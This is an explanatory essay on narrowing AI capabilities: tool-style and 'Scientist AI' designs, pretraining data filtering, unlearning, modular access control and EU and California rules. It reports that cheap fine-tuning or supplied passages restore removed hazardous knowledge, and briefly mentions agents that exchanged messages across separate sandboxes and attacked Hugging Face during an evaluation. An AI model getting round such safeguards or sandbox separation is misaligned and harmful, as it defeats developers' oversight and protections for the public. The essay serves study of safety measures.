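Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but never combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education. AlphaFold is evidence that a system with one narrow skill can have great scientific value.

To stop companies from going further, Aguirre proposes that governments track and cap the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt.

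A cap on computing power limits capability level and speed more directly than breadth, since it would restrict a huge weather model as much as a chatbot of the same size. The liability rule comes closer to limiting breadth, but a developer could avoid it by giving up autonomy rather than breadth. Autonomy is easy to restore, whereas giving a protein predictor the breadth of a chatbot would require training a new model.

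In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more fundamental way to give up autonomy. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Developers would train it to explain the world, not to achieve goals in it or please its users. It could help with research, or act as a guardrail by blocking another system's next action if it estimated that the chance of harm was too high.

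Scientist AI would be broad, so it would test whether removing goals and autonomy is enough. It might greatly reduce the risk of losing control, but a person with bad intentions could still act on its answers. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show whether such a system would be as capable as an agent.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how to get general ability without a single general agent. In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each provide a bounded service, such as translating a text or designing a component. The range of services can keep growing because one service is to develop new ones, guided by people's goals.

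Drexler's model restricts what each AI system does more than what it knows. A translation service may need extensive knowledge of the world to translate well, but its only task is translation. The model therefore addresses the risk of losing control of AI more than the risk of AI displacing people. Drexler expects AI services to make thorough automation of human tasks possible, so people could still lose their jobs, and the influence that comes with them, even if every service works as intended.

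### Would the tools stay separate?

A bundle of services can behave like one general system if software connects them. Suppose a company has one service that drafts plans, another that writes programs and a third that makes payments, and an employee reads each plan before passing it on. The company has three separate tools. Replacing the employee with a program that passes the plans on automatically would give the company something close to a general agent, even though none of the services has changed.

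Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, but thinks the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident despite running in separate sandboxes. They were general systems, however, and a translation service would have far fewer ways to do this. The risk from a bundle of services probably depends more on who or what connects them than on how many there are.

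Buyers may also prefer agents. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents outperform tools for two reasons. They don't have to wait for a person, so a program that makes trades will beat one that only recommends them. They can also learn more efficiently by choosing which experiments to run and which data to study. The rapid move from autocomplete to coding agents fits this argument.

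Branwen's argument is about autonomy, but a similar one applies to breadth. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 tasks, a general system was worth $260 million more than narrow tools before development costs. The company would choose the narrow tools only if liability and other costs cancelled that advantage.

Agents offer less advantage where mistakes are expensive and the work is already slow. A drug company that spends years on clinical trials loses little time by having a chemist approve each molecule. Where speed matters more, only rules that bind all competitors are likely to keep people involved. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce such rules because only a few companies make specialised AI hardware. He accepts that rival countries do not yet cooperate enough for this to work.

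### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data

Developers can also train a general model that lacks certain knowledge, most directly by filtering the text used in pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The researchers began with a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. They ran a simple search for these terms in the main training data. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look, and the researchers discarded the other 8% from the main phase of training. In a shorter final phase, one version of the filter used a small language model to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing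 power used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On a test of knowledge related to biological threats, they did no better than chance when they were given each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but a model can answer some of those without the relevant knowledge. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

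The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

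This is impressive compared with other methods, but it would not stop a determined attacker. One such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Getting good data might be harder. The test and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and producing truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

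Filtering training data can be more precise if it removes single tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from short quotations in English documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of biology knowledge, filtering tokens removed more medical knowledge than filtering documents.

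The effect also grew with model size. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical examinations but showed no noticeable loss on tests of other subjects.

### What filtering can't remove

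A user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave models questions about biological threats together with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. A model with access to a search engine could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, made it much harder for models to use a supplied passage, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

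O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model gives little uplift if the information is easy to find. This argument is convincing for isolated facts, but less so for a long technical paper that a novice can't understand. A filtered model might still be able to explain the paper and apply it, since both abilities come from its general training.

Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests does not depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering defends against some kinds of misuse but not against a system that deceives its overseers.

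Narrowing an AI system would probably work less well for cyberattacks than for biology. Anthropic attributes much of Mythos Preview's cyber skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and a developer could hardly remove those improvements without losing the product's main benefits.

Filters also create a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors can use alignment methods, points out that filters can remove historical events or unwelcome viewpoints from a model. Keyword filters are enough to remove specific facts, and language models make it increasingly easy to filter out more abstract ideas. Someone who alters public data can also influence models without the developers' knowledge.

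### Removing knowledge after training

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to measure how well unlearning works. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out the most sensitive details.

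Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, now usually called RMU. It changes the model's internal activity when the model reads hazardous text, while keeping its activity on harmless text close to the original. RMU reduced scores on the hazardous questions and mostly preserved general ability. Li and colleagues point out that a low score suggests that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

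Later experiments showed that the knowledge comes back quickly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared RMU with two kinds of filtering and with its own method, which suppresses a subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, this method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers, so a good method has a high number for medicine and low numbers elsewhere.

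| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| RMU, after filtering documents | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Suppression, with filtering | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Adding RMU made the model much worse at medicine but only slightly harder to retrain. Suppression required 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. All four methods also made the model worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. A developer that removed virology to prevent weapons development could therefore expect its model to be less useful to vaccine researchers.

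Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance, but they used a different test. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, which may require less relearning than answering specialised questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the model with filtered documents at the end of Glarou and Jaggi's longest attack.

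Unlearning is more useful when the developer keeps the model on its own computers, because users can't retrain it freely and the developer can apply unlearning again after any fine-tuning it allows.

### Limiting who may use a capability

A developer can also keep a dangerous capability but offer it only to people with a good reason to use it. Li and colleagues suggest giving most users a model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge, and giving approved virologists and security professionals the original. Anthropic similarly offers different levels of access to its models' cyber capabilities.

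Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be the most secure version of this, but extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM, which adds small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on virology papers, its virology module always learns from them, but the shared core learns from them only about half the time. The developer can then switch off the virology module for users who should not have that knowledge.

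Tests of GRAM covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, using a model with 800 million parameters. Switching off a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did, and the knowledge was harder to restore than after unlearning. One training run replaced five, so training took a fifth as much compute as training separate models.

The separation is not perfect. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues switched off the module for one topic, and the model still did as well on that topic as a standard model does after 61% of its training. A model trained on data filtered to exclude the topic reached 65%, so the remaining ability probably came from language that stories on different topics share. The researchers also tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject, and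 expect attackers with more data to recover some of the knowledge.

Access control depends on the developer checking users properly and keeping the complete model secure. It can't stop an approved user from misusing a capability. It also gives a few people abilities that everyone else lacks, which Forethought's researchers think could make a coup easier. Independent oversight of who has access would reduce this danger but delay approval for legitimate users.

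### How the law uses generality

Some laws treat breadth as a sign of risk. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Wang and colleagues, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition also mentions training on large amounts of data, and it applies regardless of how the developer puts the model on the market.

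"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a simpler rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. However, a model above the threshold falls outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

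Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models meet a separate test for systemic risk have further duties, such as evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. A model meets this test if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, based on factors such as how many people use them.

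California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses both breadth and computing power to decide which models it covers. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The law's safety duties apply to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

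A good reason to regulate broad models differently is that nobody can list all their uses in advance, so rules for a particular use, such as lending or hiring, may come too late or not apply at all. Wang and colleagues, however, consider general-purpose models a poor target for regulation. The same model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and these uses have little in common except technical properties such as model size and computing power. Those properties are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects, including the people and organisations around the AI system.

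That approach works better for discrimination in lending than for catastrophic risk. A terrorist won't comply with rules about how to use a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an internal evaluation. For dangers like these, regulators have to act on the model or its developer before ordinary use begins. But Wang and colleagues are right that computing power doesn't measure a model's breadth or danger.

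### What these rules miss

Specialised biological models are the clearest example of the problem. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns patterns in protein sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. The largest version had 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 315 billion tokens. Its training took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token.

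| Rule | Does the model have to be general? | Training threshold | Threshold relative to the largest ESM-2 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | Yes | 10²³ | About 18 times higher |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Yes | 10²⁵ | About 1,800 times higher |
| California's SB 53, frontier model | Yes | 10²⁶ | About 18,000 times higher |
| US executive order of 2023, biological models | No | 10²³ | About 18 times higher |

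A larger protein model would still fall outside the first three rules because it is not general. The biggest version of ESM3, a newer protein model, used about 10²⁴ operations, but it produces proteins, not text or pictures. The EU's systemic-risk test also wouldn't cover such a model, however dangerous, because the test applies only to general-purpose models.

The developers of two leading biological models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, voluntarily excluded many viruses from the training data. To test how well such filtering works, Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models with and without viral proteins. They measured how much better the models predicted the effects of mutations when enlarged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore mainly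 affected predictions about viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models.

Further training on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for less than $80 of computing time, using about 0.4% of the computing power needed to train it originally. Most of the data is public. These tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody yet has a reliable way to infer a model's ability to cause harm from the results.

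A law that applies only to general systems would therefore cover a chatbot that helps a novice run a biological tool, but not the tool itself, which may matter more to an expert. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was meant to fill this gap by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences, whether or not they were general. Its compute threshold would have been too high to cover any of the models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, but a much lower one would have covered many harmless models in university laboratories.

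Regulators could instead restrict access to the most dangerous new data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the data, performance on the other families changed little, which suggests that models need examples of a family to become good at it. Restricting access might therefore limit what anyone can add to a model, but it wouldn't affect sequences that are already public. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Li and colleagues recommend alongside unlearning, would apply no matter how the buyer designed the sequence.
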